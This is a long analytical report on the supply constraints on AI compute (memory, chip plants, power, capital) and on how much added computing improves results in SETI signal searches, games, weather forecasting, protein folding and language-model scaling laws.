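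Developers might go somewhat past nine months without losing much effective compute, but they would gain nothing from it. In the same model, a 6-month or 12-month run achieves only 6% less effective compute than the best run, and an 18-month run achieves 30% less. Epoch AI also assumes that developers could add newly bought chips to a run in progress, which weakens the case for waiting to start. If chips stopped improving, the best length would rise to only about 11 months.

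### Memory, packaging and chip plants

Memory and packaging have limited the production of AI chips more than logic has. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic.

Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC responded by raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Memory then became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the shortage should last through 2027. All three major memory suppliers had effectively sold out, and some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix, including the lithography machines.

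The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the H200. DRAM density now doubles only about once a decade, so manufacturers have to supply most of the extra memory by processing more silicon. The slowdown in Moore's law may therefore be holding back AI more through memory than through logic.

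Logic chips have been easier to obtain because AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and personal computers, but that works only for a while. If AI's use of advanced wafers doubled each year and total production stayed the same, its share would rise from 12% to 96% in three years, and further growth would then require new factories.

Chip factories are slow to build and have become more expensive. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a new plant doubles every four years, or grows by 1.19× a year. By 2015 a new plant cost about $14 billion. While transistor density grew by 1.41× a year, the plant cost per transistor still fell. But the density of mixed chips has recently grown by only about 1.08× a year. If Rock's law still holds and a plant processes the same number of wafers, the plant cost per transistor now rises by about 10% a year. The law is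 only a rule of thumb, though, and plant costs seem to have levelled off for a time in the late 1990s.

For the next few years, construction time matters more than the price of a plant. Upgrading an existing plant takes about two years, largely because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Building a new plant takes three to five years. Manufacturers therefore have to plan in 2026 for the demand they expect around 2030. If they guess too low, even a very rich AI company cannot end the shortage quickly by spending more.

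### Electricity and construction

The AI chips sold worldwide by early 2026 would together draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Cooling, networking and other equipment roughly double that figure. For comparison, a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.

Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint on the largest supercomputers. If the trends they identified continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. They think manufacturers could supply the chips and companies could find the money. But no industrial site has used that much electricity, and a developer would need permits, grid equipment and the consent of people living nearby.

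More efficient chips ease the power limit but don't remove it. Each year, the leading systems' computing speed per watt improved by 1.34× while their power use doubled. If a developer could increase its power supply by only 1.3× a year, its computing speed could grow by 1.3 × 1.34 ≈ 1.7× a year. Better chips therefore matter more when power is limited than when money is, because a company without more power can't compensate by buying more of the same chip.

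Developers can avoid needing 9 gigawatts in one place by splitting a training run between several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The sites have to exchange data during training, so they need fast connections. Splitting the run also doesn't reduce the total power required.

Construction has so far gone faster than many people feared. Epoch AI now estimates that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in about two years. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the size of Colossus 2. In 2025, Epoch AI did not expect the site to have a cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts until late 2029 or 2030.

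### Capital spending

Companies were on course in 2026 to spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. That is nearly 1% of world output and 3% of US output. This spending already takes up most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits.

Exponential growth in spending from that level soon becomes implausible. At 70% a year, $1 trillion in 2026 becomes about $8 trillion in 2030. If leading developers ran out of other people's chips to take over and still wanted to quadruple their computing power each year, spending would have to grow faster. With price-performance improving by 1.49× a year, it would have to grow by 4 / 1.49 ≈ 2.7× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $19 trillion in 2030, well over a tenth of world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

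Opinions differ on whether money is already the main constraint, but the views are compatible because companies differ greatly in their access to it. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that one gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's plans. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, whereas a smaller company that rents out chips may struggle to finance a single gigawatt.

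### Whether growth can continue to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the broadest recent assessment, was written with guidance from over 100 experts. It concludes that training compute can probably keep growing at its current rate until about 2030. It cites an estimate that chip production could support a training run 100,000 times larger than that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while current growth would require only a 10,000-fold increase. The largest runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, and the United States can probably supply enough for runs of around 10 gigawatts.

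The report's summary cites forecasts of a 125-fold increase in computing power by 2030, while the main text gives a 3,000-fold increase for growth of 5× a year. Over five years, a 125-fold increase is only 2.6× a year, which is close to the current growth in world supply. The lower figure is therefore much easier to reach, since developers could do so without taking a larger share of the world's chips.

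Bengio and colleagues note that growth in AI computing power depends on continued investment. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. They call the returns on such investments uncertain and warn that companies may cut back sharply if the revenue does not appear. The technical feasibility of further growth is therefore weak evidence that it will happen.

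Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* raised a different objection in 2025. Investors do not know how profitable a much larger model will be, so they prefer to expand in steps and check the returns after each one. But each step takes longer than the last, because larger investments need things that take longer to build.

| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Waiting time |
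|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| An upgraded chip plant | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. If earlier trends continued, one company would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but these delays would push that back to about 2035.

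The argument about incentives is sound, but the slowdown has not clearly appeared yet. More than a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic are still increasing their spending by 3× and 4× a year, and Meta's schedule has shortened. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, although Epoch AI considered one to two years normal for a project of that size. Investors have also been willing to commit to the next step before seeing the full returns on the last one. But the longest delays are still ahead, because AI companies have only recently become large enough to need new chip plants built for them.

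History also gives some reason to doubt that growth of 4× or 5× a year can continue. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that AI's training compute was growing by about 4× a year, compared with 1.5× a year for solar power capacity between 2001 and 2010 and a peak of 2× a year for mobile phone use in the 1980s.

### What happens if spending stops growing

If spending levels off, better chips would become the main source of growth in computing power. This shift would take a few years, because companies would still be adding chips to those they already owned. Suppose that sales of computing power have grown by 2.5× a year for a long time and that spending then stays flat. Installed capacity at that point equals about 1.67 times the last year's sales (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ...). The table shows how installed capacity then grows at different rates of improvement in computing power per dollar,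 if no chips are retired.

| Improvement in computing per dollar | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 5 | Total growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% a year, as since 2023 | 1.9× | 1.5× | 98× |
| 10% a year | 1.7× | 1.2× | 12× |
| None | 1.6× | 1.2× | 7× |

The rate of chip improvement hardly matters in the first year, but it makes a difference of more than tenfold after ten years. The middle row is roughly the improvement that came from cheaper transistors between the P100 and the GB300, excluding any gain in the work done per transistor. Companies eventually retire chips, so the real totals would be lower, especially in the bottom row. If spending kept growing at its present rate instead, capacity would increase about 9,500-fold in ten years.

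*Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot keep growing at its present rate beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's increase in training compute would take until about 2050. That date is consistent with the recent rate of chip improvement. Training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, and another 10,000-fold increase would take 23 years if it came only from chips improving at 1.49× a year. But that rate depended partly on shorter number formats, which can't shrink much further. At 1.3× a year, the same increase would take 35 years.

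## Case studies: signal detection, games, weather and other tasks

More computing power matters only if it improves results. This effect is easiest to measure in tasks that computers have done for decades, because records exist of both the performance and the computing power used. The radio search for signals from other civilisations is especially useful because the formula for the weakest signal a telescope can detect separates the factors that computing can improve from those it can't.

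### Signal detection and radio searches

Signal detection means deciding whether noisy data contain a faint pattern. Reporting a real signal is a hit, overlooking one is a miss, and reporting one that isn't there is a false alarm. Most detectors give each piece of data a score and report everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. When real signals are very rare, false alarms outnumber hits. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises a million false alarms in 100 million empty samples.

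Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million programme launched in 2015, is the largest search for extraterrestrial signals. Most of its radio searches look for signals within a very narrow range of frequencies, because no known natural source produces them. The frequency should also drift, since both the transmitter and the Earth are moving. A computer therefore divides the radio band into narrow channels and tests many possible drift rates in each. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) explains that the computation required grows with the number of channels and the range of drift rates. Recordings from the Green Bank Telescope, a 100-metre dish in West Virginia, have over 300 million channels, each about 2.8 hertz wide.

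Computing power thus determines how many frequencies and signal shapes astronomers can try. Sensitivity depends mainly on the telescope. For a signal narrower than one channel, the radiometer equation gives

**weakest detectable signal = threshold × (2kT / A) × √(b / 2t)**

in watts per square metre. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the noise of the receiver and sky expressed as a temperature, A is the effective area of the antenna, b is the channel width and t is the observing time. The 2 under the root is there because the receiver records two polarisations.

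Reasonable values for a 100-metre dish are T = 20 kelvin and A = 5,500 m². With 2.8-hertz channels, five minutes of observation and a threshold of ten times the noise, the weakest detectable signal is

10 × (2 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 20 / 5,500) × √(2.8 / 600) ≈ 7 × 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre

The former Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico had a radar whose beam was as bright as a 20-trillion-watt transmitter radiating in all directions. The dish in this example could detect that beam from about 500 light years away. The table shows how doubling each input changes this distance.

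| What doubles | Weakest detectable signal | Distance | Volume of space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, used to search twice as many frequencies | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Computing, used to halve the channel width | 0.71× at best | 1.19× | 1.68× |
| Observing time | 0.71× | 1.19× | 1.68× |
| Antenna area | 0.5× | 1.41× | 2.83× |

The approach in the second row has two limits. Each Green Bank spectrum covers about 18 seconds, so a signal drifting faster than 0.15 hertz per second leaves its 2.8-hertz channel before the spectrum is complete. Narrower channels would help with that signal only if the software corrected for the drift first. A channel also can't be narrower than 1/t, where t is the observation time. For a five-minute observation, that limit is 0.003 hertz.

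A shortage of computing can still reduce sensitivity. In *A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars*, Ma, Ng and colleagues (2023) averaged every eight channels together, partly to make their neural network faster to train. This reduced the signal-to-noise ratio of any signal confined to one channel by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and so shrank the volume of space in which they could detect a given transmitter by a factor of nearly five. More computing could have recovered the lost sensitivity, but only up to the radiometer limit.

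### Shostak's forecasts

Seth Shostak, the senior astronomer at the SETI Institute, has repeatedly used Moore's law to predict when astronomers will find an alien signal. In 2004 he gave the date as 2025 (Kanellos, 2004, *Intelligent life up there?*), and a decade later he gave it as 2040. Scientific American reported that he bet an audience in Bremen a cup of coffee on 2027, and he has since made the same bet for 2036. He explained in The Debrief's *SETI Astronomer Bets You a Cup of Coffee that We Find Aliens* that the speed of the search depends largely on computers and doubles about every two years, following Moore's law.

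The first date has passed without a detection. In October 2026, Croft confirmed in *The Robots are Coming* that Breakthrough Listen had still found no extraterrestrial technology. The bet on 2027 has about a year left, and the later dates are still to come.

The forecasts of when astronomers will detect an extraterrestrial signal combine a guess about how common transmitters are with an exponential trend in the number of stars searched. The trend makes the predicted date look more certain than it is. If search speed doubles every two years, overestimating the number of transmitters tenfold delays detection by only 6.6 years (2 × log₂ 10). If it doubles every five years, the delay is nearly 17 years. If nobody within range is transmitting, faster computers will never find a signal.

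The search did speed up enormously. Breakthrough Listen's early surveys at Green Bank covered 692 stars and then 1,327. Since 2022 it has also used MeerKAT, an array of 64 dishes in South Africa. Its computers there process about 1.75 trillion bits per second while other astronomers use the telescope, and search about 29,000 new stars a month. MacMahon and Czech credit cheap standard hardware and networking for making this possible, and automation for the fivefold growth in the survey's rate after its first year. The failure of the 2025 forecast is therefore weak evidence about Moore's law. Shostak was roughly right that searching would get much faster, but he had no data on how many transmitters there were to find.

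### Eight signals and a great deal of interference

False alarms have limited these searches more than a lack of computing power has. Phones, satellites and radar all produce narrow signals, some of which drift. To filter them out, astronomers point the telescope at a star for five minutes, then away from it for five, and do this three times. A signal from the star should appear only when the telescope points at the star. The survey of 1,327 stars produced 51 million detections, and 6,154 groups of them passed this test, according to *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026). Inspection by eye ruled out all of these groups. In a later search of 27 planetary systems, people inspected 14,639 events and attributed every one to interference, according to *Breakthrough Listen* (2025).

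Ma and colleagues used machine learning to search 480 hours of Green Bank data for alien signals. They had no real ones to train on, so they added simulated signals to real recordings. A neural network learned to compress each recording into a few numbers, and a large set of decision trees used those numbers to separate candidates from interference. This picked out 2.9 million of 115 million overlapping pieces of data. The team discarded the most contaminated frequencies and raised the threshold, which left 20,515 candidates. They then inspected these by eye and kept eight, from five stars. Earlier searches of data from the same stars had not found these eight.

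In May 2022 the team pointed the telescope at all five stars again with the same equipment and found nothing like the eight signals. Writing in The Conversation, they said the signals were most likely unusual interference. One repeat observation cannot rule out a transmitter that switches on and off, but there is no positive evidence for one.

Painter, Croft and colleagues (2024) later used a much simpler method in *A Novel Technosignature Search in the Breakthrough Listen Green Bank Telescope Archive*. They measured how far small blocks of data departed from the bell curve that pure noise produces. They searched 2,623 stars using years-old gaming GPUs, and according to Croft they recovered five of the eight earlier candidates. The slowest step was reading the data from storage, so faster arithmetic would have made little difference. Because no signals were confirmed, they concluded that,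 in the frequencies they covered, fewer than 1% of stars have a transmitter pointing at us that is more than about a third as bright as Arecibo's radar.

Better methods have also reduced the work of inspection. Croft describes GLOBULAR, a program that groups similar-looking interference. On one set of galaxy observations, it removed 99.3% of the false alarms that had passed the earlier filters, while recovering only slightly fewer simulated signals.

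### Fast radio bursts at the Allen Telescope Array

The most striking recent gain in speed came in a related task. Fast radio bursts are flashes from distant galaxies that last about a thousandth of a second. Thin gas in space delays the lower frequencies, by

**delay in milliseconds = 4.15 × D × (1/f₁² − 1/f₂²)**

where D measures how much gas the burst has crossed and f₁ and f₂ are the lower and higher frequencies in gigahertz. For D = 500, the burst arrives at 1.4 gigahertz about 137 milliseconds later than at 1.5. Astronomers don't know D in advance, so a conventional search tries thousands of values, shifting the frequencies back into line each time. This is called dedispersion. It is a clear case in which computing power determines how many signal shapes a search can try.

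Breakthrough Initiatives' *Revolutionary AI System Achieves 600× Speed Breakthrough* (November 2025) announced a neural network that skips this step and runs at the Allen Telescope Array in California. The array's existing software took 59 seconds to process 16.3 seconds of data, so it could not keep up with the telescope. The new system takes about 0.024 seconds to process four seconds of data, making it 600 times as fast per second of observation. Breakthrough Initiatives also reported 7% better accuracy and nearly ten times fewer false positives.

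At the pace of Moore's Law, a 600-fold gain takes more than 18 years. Astronomers were using both systems at the same observatory, and the new one runs on an Nvidia A6000, a GPU released in 2020. Transistor density can therefore explain very little of the difference. It is harder to tell how much of the rest came from the method and how much from the chips.

Skipping dedispersion probably accounts for only a small part of the speedup. *Revealing the Temporally Stable Bimodal Energy Distribution of FRB 20121102A* (2025) reports that dedispersion takes up to 70% of the computing time in one widely used family of search programs. Removing it would therefore make those programs at most 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3 times as fast. The gain was also small in the Allen team's own rough test, where a conventional dedispersion program took 13.8 seconds to search five minutes of recorded data and the neural network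 took 6.2 seconds, making it 2.2 times as fast. The network also drew three times as much power, so it used about a third more energy.

Most of the 600-fold gain therefore seems to come from how the whole system is put together. The old pipeline passed data between separate programs, while the new one sends data from the network straight into the GPU's memory and keeps it there. It also processes 32 blocks at a time, using Nvidia's software for running neural networks efficiently on its chips. Careful engineering can speed up a conventional search too. *ASTROFLOW* (2025) describes a program that keeps dedispersion and still runs more than ten times faster than real time on consumer GPUs.

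The gain in accuracy came almost entirely from fewer false alarms, since the share of simulated bursts that the system detected rose by only about one percentage point. Raising its threshold cut the false-alarm rate further, from 1.18% to 0.40%, for a loss of 0.3% of the bursts. Even that rate is high for a system that examines about eight windows of data each second. In an eight-hour observation it would produce

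225,000 × 0.004 = 900 false alarms

In a 77-minute live test on the Crab Pulsar, a star whose brightest pulses resemble fast radio bursts, the rate was much lower. The system reported six real pulses and four false alarms, but it probably missed most of the pulsar's giant pulses. The team had trained it on simulated bursts within fixed ranges of width, brightness and delay, and it is weaker near the edges of those ranges. This casts doubt on Breakthrough Initiatives' suggestion that the system can discover "completely unexpected" signals. Painter and colleagues warn that networks trained on known signal types cannot be relied on to recognise new ones.

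### Computing power in five other tasks

The broadest evidence on older tasks comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected data on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, in some cases going back to the 1950s, and fitted

**performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)**

so that b is the gain from ten times as much computing. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in performance the fitted line accounts for, a statistic called R².

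| Task | Measure of performance | Gain from 10× computing | Data points | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 104 | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error in temperature | 0.33 °F less | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0–100 | 6.7 points | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

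For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, R² was between 73% and 92%. Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49–94% of the improvement in these tasks, and that steady progress requires exponentially more of it. Three-day temperature forecasts from the US weather agency NOAA had an average error of 5.8 °F in 1972 and 3.0 °F in 2017. Based on the fitted line, reducing the error by another degree would take about 1,000 times as much computing. On a fixed budget, that increase would take 20 years if computing per dollar doubled every two years, and 72 years if it improved by 10% a year.

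The tasks themselves partly explain why better results take so much more computing. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height produces eight times as many. Chess programs look ahead through possible moves. If each position offers ten moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and six ahead means a million.

The choice of scale also matters for the games, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means an expected score of ten to one. Ten times the computing adds 242 points, which multiplies a player's odds by 10^(242/400) ≈ 4. Returns still diminish, but the effect looks much milder than "exponential input for linear output" suggests. Temperature errors and drilling results aren't measured on a logarithmic scale.

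Cheaper hardware accounted for more of the growth in computing for these tasks than it does for frontier AI now. NOAA's computing power grew by about 51% a year. If computing per dollar grew by 41% a year, cheaper hardware supplied about 83% of that growth on the logarithmic measure (ln 1.41 / ln 1.51). For chess, where computing grew by 38% a year, Moore's law could have supplied all of the growth. Go was closer to the modern pattern, with better chips and extra hardware contributing about equally. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used about 7,500 times as much computing as IBM's chess machine Deep Blue had twenty years earlier. AlphaGo's chips were about 100 times better, and it used roughly 75 times as many processors.

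Oil exploration is a form of signal detection. Companies send sound waves into the ground, record the echoes and try to recognise rock that holds oil. A successful well is a hit and a dry well is a false alarm. A dry well at sea can waste hundreds of millions of dollars. The drilling success rate is the share of a company's decisions to drill that were right. It does not count the oil fields the company missed, and a company can raise it by drilling only the safest sites.

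The oil estimate is also the least reliable of the five. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but dropped all but BP because the data were too sparse or implausible. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that growth should have raised the success rate by 228 points, but a success rate cannot rise by more than 100. The regression offsets this gain with an estimate that drilling became harder by 14 points a year, or 294 points in all. When two estimates are that large and nearly cancel, the data probably cannot separate the effect of computing from the passage of time.

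### Whether computing caused the improvement

A high R² does not show that computing produced the gains, because programmers improved their methods during the same years. Suppose that performance depends on both:

**performance = p × log₁₀(computing) + q × quality of methods**

Suppose tenfold more computing directly improves performance by p, and each unit of improvement in methods adds q. If methods improve by m units whenever computing grows tenfold, a regression on computing alone finds a slope of p + q × m, and it fits perfectly even if p is zero. Something similar happened in Go in 2008, when the program MoGo combined a powerful new search method with supercomputers. Such a regression cannot separate their effects.

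One common check is to test whether changes in computing power from one program or year to the next are matched by changes in performance, instead of comparing their levels. When Thompson and colleagues did this, most of the relationships became much weaker. R² fell from 88% to 3% in chess, from 49% to 24% in Go, from 94% to 37% for three-day weather forecasts and from 85% to 18% in oil exploration. For weather four to seven days ahead, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Only protein folding kept a high R², at 95%, but this was based on four data points.

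The test is harsh because it looks only for immediate effects, while programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine, and because comparing successive programs magnifies every error in the data. The chess test also used 82 observations where the original regression used 31, so the two chess figures are not strictly comparable. The low figures show that the original ones don't reliably measure computing's share, but computing may still have been important.

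Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power caused the improvements, mainly by citing experiments by people in each field. NOAA, for example, can give a forecast two hours of computing time instead of the usual one to see whether it improves, and it uses such tests to justify buying larger computers. They add that organisations probably wouldn't have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that made no difference. Both arguments are good evidence that more computing power helps, but they don't show how much of the past improvement it caused.

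Experiments that hold the program fixed come closer to answering that. In chess they support the regression. Deep Blue's designers expected a machine ten times as fast to gain about 200 Elo points, close to the regression's estimate of 242. But better software also had a large effect. A modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue first beat Kasparov in a game in 1996, using vastly more computing. If the ordinary computer was even 1,000 times slower than Deep Blue, the better software was worth about 700 Elo points. That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that factors other than computing explain only 12% of the variation.

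In protein folding, scores rose far less with added computing when the program stayed the same than they did across different programs. A group at the University of Washington gave one program, Rosetta, increasing amounts of computing. Thompson and colleagues describe the gains as 3–8% for each tenfold increase, but the coefficients they report are 0.3 to 0.8 points on the 100-point scale. Their regression across different programs found a gain of 6.7 points for the same increase. The difference presumably came from methods that made better use of the extra computing.

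Methods and computing can also depend on each other. Geologists knew in the late 1970s how to model rock in three dimensions, but the calculation required too much computing power to be practical until the 1980s. Wells chosen with three-dimensional models succeed about 70% of the time, compared with 30–35% for those chosen without. This improvement required both the method and the computers, so their contributions can't be cleanly separated. The same problem arises when estimating how much computing power contributes to language models' scores.

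### What later AI changed

In protein folding, the big change came from AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind entered in the field's main competition in 2020. Earlier programs mostly searched through possible shapes for one with low energy. AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures and from related proteins in other species, and scored about 92 out of 100 across the competition's targets. It used far more computing than earlier entries, so it lies close to the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted. But that line has only five points, two of which are the AlphaFold programs, and the computing figure for the first AlphaFold is a rough guess. This is too little data to show whether the new design or the extra computing mattered more. Rosetta gained little from extra computing, which suggests that running the old methods for longer could not have produced a score of 92.

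Weather prediction departed more clearly from the old trend. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on about forty years of weather records, produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. The leading conventional model needed a supercomputer for each forecast, yet GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. The European weather centre has run its own AI model alongside its conventional one since 2025.

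GraphCast saves less computing than it appears to, because much of the computing happens before the forecast. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips. The training data came from a conventional weather model, which had combined decades of scattered measurements into a complete picture of the atmosphere. GraphCast also starts each forecast from a picture of the current weather that conventional models help to produce.

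## Statistical studies and experiments on language models

Language models offer better evidence than chess or weather forecasting about what computing power contributes to progress, because researchers can train one design at many sizes, changing only the amount of computing, or hold the computing fixed and change the method. When researchers study released models, they have to rely on statistics, and they have the same difficulty separating the effects of computing and methods as they do in chess and weather forecasting.

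### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss can't reach zero, because nobody could predict every word of a text, but the part above the minimum falls as a power of training compute:

**loss = E + A × C^(−α)**

Here E is the minimum, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models on web text and found E ≈ 1.9, A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. The part above the minimum is then 2.80 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 2.26 at 10¹⁷ and 1.83 at 10¹⁸. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces it by about 19%, so equal proportional reductions need equal multiples of compute.

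The multiples are large because α is small. Halving the part above the minimum takes

2^(1/0.093) ≈ 1,700

times as much compute. That would take more than 21 years if compute doubled every two years, but under five years at 5× a year, the recent growth rate of frontier training runs. The exponent depends on the text and on how researchers split it into tokens. A team at Google DeepMind found 0.154 with other data, and at that value halving takes only 90 times as much compute.

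Loss measures what a model can do only indirectly. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, barely moving while the test is far too hard, then climbing steeply, then flattening near 100%. Researchers therefore often use the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this idea to 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and fitted

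**ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀C + period + developer + model**

where y is the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, after a correction for guessing. The period term covers improvements in method that developers share, the developer term is the "secret sauce", and the model term is whatever is left over.

They estimated β at 0.79. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.79 ≈ 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69% or from 80% to 90%. The other terms can be converted into compute by dividing them by β. For the latest models the period term is 0.692, so shared progress was worth

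10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

times as much compute as in the first period. Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models scored as well as those of a typical small developer with 60 times the compute, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold.

Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. The study's best-known result, that compute explains 80–90% of performance, applies to the top models. The table shows, in log-odds, how the regression accounts for two changes. The first is the rise in the top score from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is the decrease in the size of the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

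| Source of the change | Top model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

By this account, extra compute alone would have raised the top score by more than it actually rose. But the comparison starts from Llama 2 70B, the best early model in the data, even though GPT-4 had come out four months before it. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4 scores 126 and Llama 2 70B scores 114. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which came out 19 months apart. At the usual 5× a year, frontier training compute would have grown only about 13-fold in that time. That would add 0.9 to the log-odds, not much more than the 0.7 from shared progress. The study is good evidence that top models outperform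 others because of their compute, but it probably overstates compute's contribution to the advance of the frontier.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If that estimate is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and more than half of the puzzling −1.3 for the individual model disappears. When they repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose size and training data came from the same source as the estimate, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier. Returns to compute also look lower among large models. For the 61 larger models from major developers, β was 0.47 instead of 0.79, although a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

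The study relies mainly on one benchmark, although results on a mathematics test were similar. It leaves out reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, because the data did not include how much compute these models use while answering. When the team added the ten excluded models, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

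Below the frontier, improvements in method matter much more. Minitron 4B slightly outscored Flan UL2 with a fiftieth of the training compute, and with small developers included, the compute needed to pass 15% fell about 8,000-fold. Some of this saving depends on larger models. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate the original, and the comparison omits the compute Nvidia had spent on that original. A company can reproduce last year's capabilities with much less compute in this way, but only after someone has trained the large model.

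### Where algorithmic progress came from

A 2024 study estimated that better methods had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The components they replaced included the activation function (which shapes each artificial neuron's output), the method of encoding word order, the normalisation of signals between layers, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser that adjusts the parameters.

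Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the Transformer's, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions, such as better training data, the total improvement stayed below 100-fold.

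They then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains grew with scale. Modern and early Transformers improved at almost the same rate (α = 0.093 and 0.089). The LSTM improved more slowly, at 0.067. When one design has a higher exponent, its advantage keeps growing. Setting the two fitted curves equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives

**compute saved by the Transformer ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39**

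Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

Changing the balance between a model's size and its training data also brings a benefit that grows with scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended using most extra compute to train larger models. In 2022 the Google DeepMind team found that size and data should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they used to test it. For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023, the older rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the newer one gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at this scale.

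Extrapolating to the same scale, they put the gain from LSTMs to early Transformers at 352-fold, and that from all the changes whose benefit does not grow with scale at 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the three gains make 3,360 before rounding. The share that came from the two scale-dependent changes is

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln 3,360 ≈ 88%

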